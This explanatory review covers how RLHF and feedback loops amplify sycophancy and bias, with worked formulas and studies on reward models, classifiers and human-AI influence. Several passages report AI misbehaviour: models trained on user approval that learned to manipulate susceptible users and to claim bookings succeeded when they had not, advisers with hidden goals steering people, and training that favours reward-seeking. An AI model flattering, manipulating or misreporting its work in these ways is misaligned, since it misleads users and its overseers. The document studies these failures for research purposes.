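Suppose the base model agrees with the user about muscle and fat 30% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time. Every correction gets a reward of 0, and every agreeing answer gets ln 1.5. At k = 1, m₁ is 1.5 and m₀ is 1, so Z = 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 = 1.15. Agreement rises by 0.21 × 0.5 / 1.15 = 0.09, from 30% to 39%. At k = 5, m₁ is 1.5⁵, about 7.6, and agreement rises to 76%.

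The table repeats the calculation for other pressures, and for a base model that agrees only 1% of the time.

| Pressure k | Odds of agreement multiplied by | Agreement, starting from 30% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 39% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 49% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 76% | 7.1% |
| 10 | 57.7 | 96% | 37% |

The raters are the same in every row. They prefer agreement by odds of 1.5 to 1, and at k = 1 training multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by the same 1.5. A base model that agreed half the time would then agree 60% of the time, matching the raters. At k = 5 it would agree 88% of the time, well above the raters' 60%. Shapira and colleagues use "amplification" more broadly, for any rise above the base model, so they would also count the move from 30% to 39%.

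The factor p(1 − p) is zero when the base model always or never agrees with the false claim, because training can only shift probability between agreeing and disagreeing answers that the model already gives. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a base model confident in its own knowledge, whatever the user believes, is effectively protected. That holds for moderate pressure, but the last column shows that a model that initially agrees only 1% of the time can still come to agree often when the pressure is high enough.

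### Picking the best of several answers

An operator can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-N selection, the assistant writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them and the user sees only the top one. Shapira and colleagues show that this has the same kind of effect. Let U(y) be the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than y. Then

change in average g = N × Cov(g, U^(N − 1)).

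The weight now depends on an answer's rank instead of the exponential of its reward, and N has the role that k had. A tiny gap in scores can therefore have a large effect if it is consistent. Suppose every answer that agrees with the user scores even slightly higher than every correction. The selected answer will then agree whenever at least one of the N does, which happens with probability 1 − 0.7^N if the base model agrees 30% of the time. That is 51% for two answers, 76% for four and 94% for eight. In practice the scores of the two groups overlap, so agreement grows more slowly with N.

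### How often reward models favour agreement

Whether this happens depends on the reward gap in actual reward models. Shapira and colleagues measured that gap in three public reward models trained on human comparisons, based on DeBERTa-v3, OpenLLaMA-3B and Beaver-7B. The models have from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The prompts came from SycophancyEval, a test that Sharma and colleagues released with their study. It takes questions from collections such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA and adds pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggests an answer, as in the muscle and fat example. In others the assistant has already answered, and the user says the answer doesn't seem right and asks whether the assistant is sure. For each prompt, Shapira and colleagues generated 128 answers, instructing a language model to support the user's stance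 in 64 of them and to put factual accuracy first in the other 64. They then compared the two groups' average rewards.

Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer, and it was similar for all three reward models, including the larger ones. On most prompts, the reward favoured correction, so optimisation should have made the assistant more accurate there.

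Some of the gap may reflect style, because the instruction to support the user probably produced warmer and more confident answers, and Shapira and colleagues didn't control for length or tone. Agreeing with the user also isn't a factual error in every prompt. One template has the user suggest the correct answer, and one printed example asks for the assistant's favourite colour. The 30 to 40% is therefore a rough estimate of how often reward models favour false answers.

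In a second experiment, Shapira and colleagues tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. They sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N selection to a different model, a version of Llama 3 that had been through instruction tuning but not RLHF. As N grew, agreement increased on the prompts with a positive gap and decreased on those with a negative one. Some success was unsurprising because they used the same reward model for sorting and selection, but the gap did carry over from one model's answers to another's. A version of the same Llama model trained with RLHF was also more sycophantic than its predecessor across the full set of prompts. This fits the theory, although one pair of models can't establish how common the pattern is.

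### When the leaning doesn't grow

Agreement stays the same or falls when the weights of agreeing answers are no larger on average than those of corrections. Counting how often raters prefer agreement doesn't reliably test this condition, and neither does comparing average rewards. Shapira and colleagues give counterexamples to both.

Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward than corrections. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons, but B, their average reward advantage, is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.09. Training under very weak pressure would therefore make the assistant slightly less agreeable.

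This protection doesn't last as k increases. At k = 1, the terrible answers have almost disappeared, ordinary agreeing answers have become more common, and agreement has risen from 30% to 37%. The average reward gap reliably predicts the change in agreement only when k is small.

Rare, excellent corrections can also reverse the effect of training on agreement. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 99 in 100 corrections have a reward of 0 and the remaining one has a reward of 3. At k = 1, agreement rises from 30% to 49%. At k = 5, the excellent correction is weighted so heavily that agreement falls to 0.2%. More optimisation helps here, provided the base model sometimes writes such an answer and the reward model scores it highly. An operator who tested only a lightly trained version would wrongly expect the final version to agree more often than the base model.

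### Agreement without biased raters

The theorem treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. A habit it learns on prompts where that habit is rewarded can therefore spread to prompts where it isn't. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) produced sycophancy this way without human raters.

Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. Except in a control run, each prompt included a suggested answer, such as "D", from another person. The suggestions were right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the training run. After 100 updates, they tested each model on 512 questions with wrong suggestions. They measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option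 when that option was suggested than when a different wrong option was suggested.

The models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion. In the 10%, 25% and control runs, suggestions had almost no effect by the end. With four options, a suggestion that is right a quarter of the time is no better than a guess, so the model had nothing to gain from following it. At 50%, following the suggestion was better than guessing, and a model weak at arithmetic could earn more reward by copying the suggestion than by calculating the answer.

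Agreement always led to a wrong answer on the test questions, so the theorem applied to those prompts alone would have predicted less agreement. Agreement increased instead, because it had been rewarded on other prompts. The same could happen with human feedback, even if every biased rater were removed. If the users in the training prompts are usually right, accurate raters will usually reward agreement, and the assistant may learn to agree even when the user is wrong.

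Soubki and colleagues describe such side effects with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average of a trait changes between generations. For a trait that depends only on the text of the prompt and answer, it reads

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s),

where s is the amount of the trait in an answer and ω is the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. If ω is e^(k r)/Z, this is Shapira and colleagues' theorem. The Price equation also holds for one small step of imperfect training, because it uses the probabilities the model actually has. In the arithmetic runs, the summed covariances came within 0.033 of the measured change in sycophancy. The equation accounts for changes after each update and can't forecast the rest of a run.

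Soubki and colleagues call a trait that spreads this way a hitchhiker. They also tracked 15 features of another model's internal activity during 20 training updates on arithmetic word problems. Features that initially accompanied correct answers generally strengthened, those that accompanied wrong answers generally weakened, and those unrelated to reward stayed near their original level overall. Most of the change happened within about five updates, while accuracy kept improving.

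*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), from Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL*, a separate forum post, uses a toy mathematical model to study when training favours reasoning about how to obtain reward over habits that happen to earn it. Its hypothesis is that more varied training makes this reward-seeking more likely to emerge. One plausible reason is that a trick that helps only with arithmetic is reinforced only by arithmetic tasks, whereas a habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced by every task. In the toy model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training must be for it to take over. This threshold is close to a straight line when both quantities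 are plotted on logarithmic scales.

For an assistant trained on ratings, what the grader wants is whatever earns approval. If the hypothesis also holds for such assistants, training on a broad mix of rated tasks might favour a general habit of pleasing the grader over a separate bias on each topic, but this is an extrapolation from a toy model.

### Training on users' ratings

A company can also train its assistant on feedback from its users, such as a thumbs up or down at the end of a conversation. The person who wrote the prompt is then also the rater, and Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to be the worst for sycophancy. Users also know less than trained raters about whether an answer was correct or whether the assistant did what it promised.

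In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and colleagues trained language models to win approval from simulated users in settings that included therapy-style conversations and booking services. The models learned to encourage harmful habits in users who wanted encouragement, and to report that a booking had succeeded when it hadn't.

In one set of experiments, only 2% of the simulated users responded well to manipulation. The models learned to recognise those users from the conversation and manipulate them, while treating the others acceptably. The covariance theorem helps to explain this, because the shift depends on the answers and rewards for a given prompt. If the prompt reveals what kind of user is writing, a behaviour can become strong in conversations with one kind of user and stay absent elsewhere. A test that averages over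 all users could easily miss manipulation that affects at most 2% of them.

Other language models played the users, so the study doesn't show how many real people would reward such behaviour. The concern about user ratings became much more concrete after OpenAI's 2025 sycophancy incident. Shapira and colleagues cite reports that traced the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. Williams and colleagues also tried using other language models as judges to filter the training data. This sometimes helped, but in some cases the manipulation became subtler, presumably because the judges removed only the obvious examples.

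### A penalty for agreement

If the reward model overpays agreement, the operator can subtract the excess. Shapira and colleagues propose a corrected reward for prompts that contain a false belief:

corrected reward = r − λA,

where A is 1 if the answer agrees with the belief and 0 otherwise. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from rising above the base model's rate is

λ = (1/k) × ln(m₁ / m₀),

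or zero if that number is negative. In the worked example, it equals ln 1.5 whatever the pressure, which cancels the raters' leaning and returns agreement to 30%. Among all the models that satisfy this limit, the corrected one is the closest in KL divergence to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. It therefore keeps as much as possible of whatever else the raters taught.

The limit is modest, since an assistant that endorsed the false claim 30% of the time before RLHF still does so afterwards. A separate λ for every prompt would also take too much computation at scale. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a single λ for all false-belief prompts, which holds average agreement steady but lets it rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

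The main practical difficulty is building the detector that supplies A. It has to recognise agreement expressed through emphasis or omission, and the operator has to know which users are mistaken, because penalising agreement with a user who is right would make the assistant less accurate. Training will also reinforce agreeing answers that the detector misses. Suppose it catches 90% of agreeing answers and wrongly flags 10% of corrections. With the penalty from the worked example, agreement at k = 5 rises from 30% to 44%, compared with 76% without the penalty. At k = 10, it reaches 76% even with the penalty, because the agreeing answers that the detector misses keep their full advantage and come to make up most of the assistant's answers.

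Shapira and colleagues derive the penalty but don't test it. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and found that best-of-N selection then chose fewer sycophantic answers. It is still unknown whether the minimal penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one.

### Measuring amplification in classifiers

Amplification also occurs in models that only predict labels. In *Men Also Like Shopping* (2017), Zhao and colleagues studied a system that identifies the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. The person cooking was a woman in 67% of the cooking images in its training data, but in 84% of the system's cooking predictions for new images.

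Their measure starts with the share of an activity's images that show a particular group:

b(activity, group) = images of the activity with that group / images of the activity with any group.

The measure uses only the pairs of activity and group in which the group has more than an equal share of the activity in the training data. For each pair, it subtracts that share, b, from the group's share in the model's predictions, and it then averages the differences over activities. The difference for cooking is 0.84 − 0.67 = 0.17. The average over all activities was about 0.05.

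A classifier can exaggerate a majority for a similar reason, even though no reward model is involved. Suppose a set of photographs clearly shows stoves but not the cooks, 67% of whom are women. A classifier that always answers "woman" will be right 67% of the time, while one that answers "woman" at random in 67% of cases will be right only 56% of the time (0.67² + 0.33²). Always choosing the most likely label is more accurate, but it turns a 67% majority into 100% of the answers. Best-of-N selection similarly keeps the top candidate and discards the rest.

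Zhao and colleagues' remedy also resembles the agreement penalty. They constrained the predictions as a whole so that each activity's gender ratio stayed close to the ratio in the training data. This removed between 40% and 50% of the amplification with little loss of accuracy. Both methods aim to keep an existing bias from growing, but neither corrects it.

*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) identifies two weaknesses in the 2017 measure. First, it ignores how common each group is overall. If men make up 70% of the people in a dataset but only 60% of those doing an activity, women do that activity more than expected, yet the older measure treats it as male-biased. Second, it merges two different errors. A model may wrongly predict cooking because an image shows a woman, or wrongly predict a woman because the image shows a stove.

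Their measure keeps these errors apart. For the first, it uses

Δ = P(model predicts the activity | group) − P(activity | group),

where the second probability comes from the labelled data. For the other direction, the group and the activity swap places. Each Δ counts as positive amplification if it strengthens an association already present in the training data and as negative if it weakens one. The score is the average over all pairs of group and activity.

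The same calculation works for a comment filter. Suppose raters label 20% of comments in African American English and 10% of other comments as toxic, and the trained filter flags 30% and 10%. The amplification for the first group is 0.10, the filter's rate minus the raters' rate. If the filter had flagged exactly 20% of that group's comments, the amplification would be zero, even if people who speak the dialect considered only 5% of them toxic.

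## How the model changes the feedback it receives

Most comment filters are retrained many times, and the labels for each new round depend partly on the current model. Its scores may determine which comments reviewers see, and may also influence their judgment if the scores are visible to them. Either effect can cause a bias to build up over time, even if the model fits its labels accurately in each round.

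### When the model chooses what people judge

Suppose a site sends reviewers only the comments that its filter scores as most toxic. Reviewers can correct the score of a harmless comment that the filter rated high, but they never see a veiled insult that it rated low, so the filter can't learn from that mistake. In *Human-Algorithm Interaction Biases in the Big Data Cycle*, Nasraoui and Shafto (2016) compare this one-sided checking to confirmation bias, people's habit of looking for evidence that supports what they already believe.

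Nasraoui and Shafto adapted their framework from research on how languages evolve. Each person learns a language from earlier speakers and then produces the speech that the next person learns from. Under certain assumptions, a long chain of learners ends up with a language that reflects the learners' prior expectations and retains nothing of the original data. One of those assumptions is that the situations each learner encounters don't depend on what the previous learner concluded. They replace the chain of people with successive versions of a model and drop that assumption, because a recommender system or filter affects which examples come next.

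Sun, Nasraoui and Shafto, in *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction*, turned the framework into simulations. The model has to predict whether one user will find an item, such as a film, relevant. Each round has four steps:

1. The current model h gives every available item x a probability of being relevant, p(relevant | x, h).
2. A selection rule picks an item to show.
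3. The user labels the item as relevant or irrelevant, or ignores it.
4. The model trains on the enlarged set of labels.

In general, the chance of showing item x is

p(x | h) = (1 − ε) × p_seen(x | h) + ε × q(x),

where q is ordinary random sampling, ε is the share of items chosen that way, and p_seen depends on the model. Under filtering, which imitates a recommender system, p_seen is proportional to the item's predicted relevance. Under active learning, it is proportional to the model's uncertainty, 1 − p(ŷ | x, h), where ŷ is the label the model considers more likely. The table shows what each rule would do with just three items and no random share.

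| Predicted relevance | Chance of being shown: filtering | Active learning | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 63% | 8% | 33% |
| 0.50 | 33% | 83% | 33% |
| 0.05 | 3% | 8% | 33% |

Filtering can move the decision boundary, the point where predicted relevance crosses 0.5. Suppose relevant items average 2 on some scale and irrelevant ones average −2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A simple model puts the boundary halfway between the averages, at 0, and 2.3% of relevant items fall below it. The filter mostly shows items well above the boundary, so the relevant items that get labelled average more than 2. If the model's estimate of that average rises to 2.6, the boundary moves to 0.3 and 4.5% of relevant items fall below it. The filter is then even less likely to show these items, although every label the user gave was correct.

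Nasraoui and Shafto define the human blind spot as the items that a person has little or no chance of seeing. The algorithm's blind spot consists of the items it is unlikely to receive a label for. The two can differ because people ignore many of the items they see. In the simulations, Sun and colleagues counted the relevant items whose predicted relevance was below 0.5. Under proportional selection, such an item could still appear occasionally, so the count measures how many relevant items are at risk of staying hidden.

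### Blind spots in simulation

The first simulations used 2,000 artificial items in two overlapping clusters like the ones above. The model started with 100 labelled items from each cluster and went through 200 rounds. Sun and colleagues repeated this process 40 times. The simulated user's tastes never changed, and items were chosen at random only in the random condition.

With random selection or active learning, the model's boundary approached the true one. With filtering, the model came to classify fewer and fewer items as relevant, a shift of nearly two standard deviations. More feedback made this worse. The blind spot grew by 1.2 standard deviations when the user labelled every item shown, by 0.8 when the user labelled half of them, and hardly at all when the user labelled only one in a hundred.

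These figures measure how consistent the effect was across runs, but the number of hidden items was small. The blind spot began at about 7 of 200 relevant items (3.5%), and Sun and colleagues reported 4% under filtering, an increase of perhaps one item.

A second set of simulations used real ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. Sun and colleagues began with one very active user, counted films rated above 3 out of 5 as "relevant", and had the model predict relevance from genre. Under filtering, the blind spot reached 75% of the relevant films in the test set. Part of it was probably there from the start, since genre is a weak guide to whether someone will like a particular film. But it also grew significantly between the first and last rounds, for this user and for seven others.

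Active learning was less predictable on the real ratings. In the paper's results table, it shrank the blind spot for seven of the eight users and enlarged it for one. The table has a decrease for the first user, but the text has an increase. With random selection, the blind spot shrank for five users and grew for two. With only 200 new labels, chance can move a boundary either way, so an operator can't assume that a selection rule is harmless just because it doesn't favour relevant items.

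The balance of the starting data also mattered. A model that began with equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant items classified 98.2% of the artificial test items correctly before the first round. With ten times as many of one kind as the other, accuracy was 94% or 95%, depending on which kind was more common, and the boundary then moved further during the 200 rounds. Websites often start with such an imbalance because new users tend to rate things they already like.

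These results come from simulations with no human participants, and Sun and colleagues list human experiments as future work. Real users can search for items themselves or hear about them from friends, so they would find some of the items a filter hides. Their tastes may also change to suit what they see, which the simulations don't model.

### When people don't respond

In practice, people decide whether to give feedback at all. Sun and colleagues model this choice as

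P(respond) = U(respond) / (U(respond) + U(ignore)),

where U is how worthwhile each option seems to the user. Effort lowers the value of responding, and anger may raise it. If angry users respond more often than satisfied ones, the feedback will make a product look worse than most users find it.

Sun and colleagues simulated the opposite case, a user who was ten times as likely to label an item if it was relevant. If half the items shown are relevant, about 91% of the labels (10 out of 11) will be "relevant". With random selection, the model came to classify too many items as relevant and the blind spot shrank, so a small blind spot does not prove that the feedback is unbiased. With filtering, the user's preference did not significantly change the blind spot, presumably because the filter already showed mostly relevant items.

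Chat assistants face a similar problem, because raters usually compare answers that the assistant itself has written. Take the assistant that endorses a user's false belief in 30% of its answers. If it writes two answers independently, there is a 42% chance that one agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Once training has raised the rate of agreement to 96%, that chance falls to 8%. Raters can reverse the tendency only by choosing the correction in these mixed pairs, which now appear about a fifth as often.

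Nasraoui and Shafto suggest two kinds of remedy. The first, which they call an antidote, is applied after training, for example by loosening the relevance boundary so that borderline items are shown. The second, reactive learning, changes how items are selected during the loop to compensate for the bias. The simplest change is to show some items at random, which means setting ε above zero. With 1,000 items and ε = 0.1, about 1,000 of the first 10,000 showings are random, and each item has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in those random showings. The drawback is that one showing in ten ignores what the user seems to want.

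### When the model's answer changes the judgment

The simulated user gave the same label whatever the model predicted, but people who see a model's answer may change their own. Glickman and Sharot tested this in experiments with 1,401 participants, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. In one, people saw 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were more happy or more sad. They chose "sad" about 53% of the time, and the researchers then trained a neural network on their answers. According to Website Planet's summary of the findings, small human biases can grow through repeated interaction between people and AI, and may leave people more biased than they were at the start.

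Experts with time to think might be harder to sway than people making half-second judgments of faces. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested such experts in a trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. Fifty specialists in causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They analysed an advisory programme for farms in a fictional cooperative and recommended whether to expand or end it.

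The analysis involved four choices, each with two defensible options. One, for example, was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026). For each participant and each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, without participants' knowledge. The agent also had hidden instructions to stay honest, not to falsify data and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way (KIberblick, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, 2026).

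On the four choices before the final recommendation, participants picked a given option 86% of the time when the agent argued for it and about 14% when it argued against it, a difference of 72 percentage points. The agent also had an assigned view on the recommendation itself, but its effect there was smaller and not statistically significant (17 points, p = 0.069). The agent's leanings on the earlier choices mattered more. In an exploratory analysis, they alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common one would have been right 61% of the time.

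Participants rarely acknowledged this influence. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. An operator who asks raters whether an AI suggestion swayed them will therefore miss much of its influence. Turner makes the same point about disclosure of AI use.

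The trial was small and used a single task, and KIberblick reports that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had begun. Both options were defensible, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and the result shows influence but not bias. The coin flips gave participants different agents, so the leanings roughly cancelled out across the group. In ordinary use, everyone who works with the same agent is influenced in the same direction, as are raters who secretly consult the same chatbot.

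### Errors that people leave in place

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, studied a task with a right answer. In the study, 1,339 teachers working in Greece reviewed a piece of student work that already had a deliberately wrong mark, either too harsh or too lenient. The mark was labelled at random as coming from a person or from an AI. In the harsh version that Silicon Canals describes, the work deserved eight but had received five, and the teachers could see everything they needed to work this out.

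*AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*, in The Educator, describes a study that measured the gap between each teacher's revised mark and the fair one. When the original mark was harsh, the gap was 22% larger if that mark was labelled as AI-generated. When the original mark was lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference.

Both groups saw the same wrong mark, so the 22% measures only the effect of believing that an AI had produced it. A suggested mark may also sway teachers whoever it comes from, but that effect would occur in both groups and would be on top of the 22%. If a school system trained a grading model on the revised marks, the model would learn some of the harshness that teachers had left in place, even though every mark would be recorded as checked by a teacher.

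Suggestions can also stop raters from admitting that they don't know, which is useful feedback. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, gave 3,132 people difficult questions that they could decline to answer, chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong. With AI advice available, participants almost stopped declining, whether they had asked for the advice or it appeared unasked. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, and nearly twice as confident.

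The low accuracy is partly due to the choice of questions, and ordinary AI advice would be right more often. For training, it matters more that participants said "I don't know" less often. When a rater skips a hard example, the operator can see that the label is missing and get one elsewhere, perhaps from an expert. If the rater copies a wrong suggestion instead, the operator receives a confident label, and several raters who copy the same suggestion appear to agree. Paying participants for correct answers and penalising wrong ones made them more careful, but they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI.

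People may also approve of advice that misled them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 participants rated the options in everyday decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden goal of promoting a worse option, and one version also used established influence tactics. These advisers raised the odds of preferring a worse option roughly five- to eightfold.

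In the financial scenarios, 97.5% of participants called the neutral adviser helpful, compared with 86.8% and 78.9% for the two kinds of misleading adviser. In the emotional scenarios, such as a fight with a close friend, 87.2% called the neutral adviser helpful, compared with 86.5% and 75.6% for the misleading ones. Training on these ratings would barely penalise the better-rated misleading adviser in emotional conversations, where it scored only 0.7 percentage points below the neutral one.

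None of these experiments trained a model on human judgments that an earlier model had influenced. Sun and colleagues retrained their model after each round of feedback, but the simulated user's judgment couldn't change. Glickman and Sharot trained a network on judgments that people had made before seeing its answers. In the trials with analysts and teachers, the AI or its label changed people's judgments, but the researchers didn't train a model on those judgments. A full test would train one model on judgments from people who had seen the previous model's output and another on judgments from people who hadn't, then repeat this for several rounds.

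### A two-line model of the loop

Until someone runs that test, a simple calculation can show how the two halves would combine:

human leaning = h + k × model leaning

next model leaning = g × human leaning

Here a leaning is the number of percentage points above an even split, so raters who choose agreeing answers 60% of the time have a leaning of 10. The variable h is the raters' own leaning, k is the share of the model's leaning that they adopt, and g is the amplification within one round of training.

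Suppose h = 10, k = 0.3 and g = 1.1, and the first model has no leaning. The table shows how the loop proceeds from there.

| Round | Human leaning | Model leaning after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 14.6 |
| 3 | 14.4 | 15.8 |
| 4 | 14.7 | 16.2 |
| Final level | 14.9 | 16.4 |

The model's leaning settles where another round would leave it unchanged, at

g × h / (1 − g × k) = 11 / 0.67 = 16.4.

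Of these 16.4 points, 10 are the raters' own, 1 comes from amplification in a single round, and 5.4 come from raters adopting the model's leaning and returning it through their feedback. An operator who surveyed the raters in round 4 would find a leaning of 14.7 points and might attribute all of it to them, although nearly a third came from the model.

The final level of the model's leaning depends on k. If an AI label increased k by 22%, the figure from the grading experiment, it would settle at 18.4. If half the ratings came from people who hadn't seen the model's output, the average k would be 0.15 and the leaning would settle at 13.2.

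### Loops that don't settle

As g × k approaches 1, the final level rises steeply. At exactly 1, the leaning grows by g × h every round, and above 1 it grows by more each round. In practice, growth stops at a leaning of 50 points, when the model always gives the favoured answer.

A loop can reach that ceiling even when g × k is below 1. The analysts in the Anthropic trial chose an option 36 points more often than an even split when the agent fully favoured it. A full leaning is 50 points, so k is 36/50, or 0.72. With h = 10 and g = 1.1, the formula then gives 52.9, which is above the maximum of 50. Raters probably follow a model less closely than analysts follow an agent that argues its case for an hour, so 0.72 is likely too high for ordinary labelling. The trial still suggests that k = 0.3 isn't an extreme assumption.

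Raters may also react against the model, which makes k negative. At k = −0.3, the leaning settles at 8.3, lower than the 11 it would reach if raters ignored the model. A stronger reaction can make the leaning swing more widely each round instead of settling. At k = −1, its values after successive rounds are 11, −1.1, 12.2, −2.4 and 13.7. Such swings could happen if an operator told raters to punish agreement whenever a model was flattering, then withdrew the instruction when the next model was too blunt.

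Even a stable loop won't stay at one value if the raters change. Suppose h varies from round to round with a standard deviation of 3 points. With k = 0.3 and g = 1.1, the model's leaning varies by about 3.5 points around its average. With k = 0.8, it varies by about 7, because each round passes on most of the previous deviation. Several rounds in the same direction could therefore result from ordinary variation in who did the rating. An operator who changed the instructions in response would add another disturbance.

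## How operators steer a model directly during training

Raters influence a model by judging its data and output. An operator can also change how the model learns while training is running. *Interactive Training* (Zhang, Lu and Deng, 2025) reports that Meta's developers manually restarted training of their language model OPT at least 35 times after hardware failures. When training went wrong, they also chose which saved copy of the model to go back to.

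Zhang and colleagues built a dashboard that lets an operator intervene in a training run without stopping it. The operator can change the learning rate (the size of each parameter update), alter the training data or return to an earlier copy of the model. In one test, an expert adjusted the learning rate by hand while GPT-2, a small, older language model, trained on a standard text dataset. The model ended with a lower validation loss than one trained on a fixed schedule. In another test, OpenAI's o4-mini read the training logs and halved, doubled or kept the learning rate at each step. Its adjustments allowed a run to recover after starting at 500 times the fixed schedule's rate.

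A learning rate doesn't encode an opinion about which comments are toxic. Even so, Zhang and colleagues accept that different experts would intervene differently and end up with different models, so their software logs every intervention for later replay. An operator who can rearrange how the model represents its data can introduce their own ideas more directly.

### Dragging points on a map of the model

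A neural network passes each input through a series of layers, and each layer turns it into a new list of numbers. These lists are the model's internal, or latent, representation of the data. If two photographs have similar lists, the later layers tend to produce similar outputs for them.

*Human in the Latent Loop (HILL)* (Geissler, Krupp and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets people rearrange this representation by hand. HILL reduces each of the lists from a middle layer to two numbers, so that every example becomes a dot on a flat map. The colour of a dot shows its class, a cross marks the centre of each class, and a black border marks examples the model gets wrong. The user pauses training, drags single dots or whole classes to new positions, and resumes. After the first epoch (one pass through the training data), HILL freezes the small extra layers that draw the map, so any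 later movement of the dots comes from changes in the model itself.

HILL doesn't write the new positions into the model. It treats them as a teacher, borrowing from knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. In outline, the loss becomes

loss = (1 − α) × classification loss + α × human loss + λ × |1 − scale|.

The classification loss is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. The human loss measures how far the model's layout departs from the user's in the position of the class centres, the spread of each class and the distance between classes. Geissler and colleagues set α to 0.5, which gives the two losses equal weight. The last term, with λ at 0.1, keeps the overall scale of the model's features steady.

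The first two terms sometimes agree and sometimes conflict. If the user drags a photograph of a cat from among the dogs towards the other cats, both terms push the model the same way. If the user moves the whole cat class next to the dogs because both are animals, the human loss draws the classes together while the classification loss penalizes the model for confusing them.

The study had fourteen participants, with an average age of 27 and widely varying experience of machine learning. Each tried to improve two models. One sorted small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset, into ten classes such as "bird" and "automobile". The other recognised physical activities from PAMAP2, a set of wearable-sensor recordings. Both models first trained for 25 epochs without intervention. Participants could then edit the map at epochs 25, 30, 35 and 40, and after each round HILL displayed the model's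 new scores on the validation data.

Nobody told the participants how to move the points. Most pulled stray points towards the centre of their class. Many also moved whole classes apart; one said, "Let's get the airplane away from the bird." Some grouped related classes, with animals on one side and vehicles on the other. Participants often left a class alone if it already looked tidy. A few reversed their approach when the scores disappointed them.

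The best run on CIFAR-10 reached 87.3% accuracy, 1.6 percentage points above a baseline without human edits. The best run on PAMAP2 reached 75%, a gain of about 2.2 points. Even the worst runs beat the baseline, and most of the improvement followed the first edit. Geissler and colleagues conclude that human guidance improves performance while maintaining generalisation, but also risks building users' biases into a model.

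### Luck, human insight or a better loss

Some of the gain could be luck. Two training runs with identical settings rarely end with identical accuracy, because random numbers determine the starting parameters and the order of the data. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* (2021) reports that this randomness alone can produce a difference of half a percentage point on CIFAR-10. For *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023), Jordan trained 60,000 networks for each of several training durations. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.56 points after 4 epochs, 0.19 after 16 and 0.15 after 64.

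The best of 14 runs will score above the mean by chance alone. If scores are normally distributed, it will be 1.7 standard deviations above on average, or about 0.3 points using Jordan's standard deviation for 16 epochs. HILL's network was less accurate than Jordan's, so its accuracy could vary more between runs. If its errors were independent and the validation set had 10,000 images, the standard deviation would be at most 0.35 points, which would put the best of 14 runs about 0.6 points above the mean. The reported gain of 1.6 points is much larger.

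The worst edited runs are better evidence than the best ones, because even they beat the baseline on both datasets. If the edits had done nothing, the baseline would have had a 1 in 15 chance of finishing below all 14 edited runs on one dataset, and about a 1 in 225 chance of doing so on both. Something in the procedure therefore probably raised accuracy on the validation data.

Classes can become compact and well separated without human intuition. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) describes how ordinary training, if it goes on long enough, makes each class more compact and spaces the class centres evenly. Participants' most common edits pushed the model in the same direction. *Contrastive-center loss for deep neural networks* (Qi and Su, 2017) adds a loss term that also encourages compact, well-separated classes and requires only the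 labels.

HILL's participants could see those labels as colours on the map. Someone who drags a stray blue dot to the other blue dots repeats information already in the classification loss. Grouping animals apart from vehicles adds outside knowledge, but Geissler and colleagues don't report separate results for each strategy. Participants with very different strategies all beat the baseline, so the extra loss term may have mattered more than what any of them knew. A control run with automatic edits would help to settle this. If it also gained 1.6 points, the tool would still be useful, but it wouldn't need a person to operate it.

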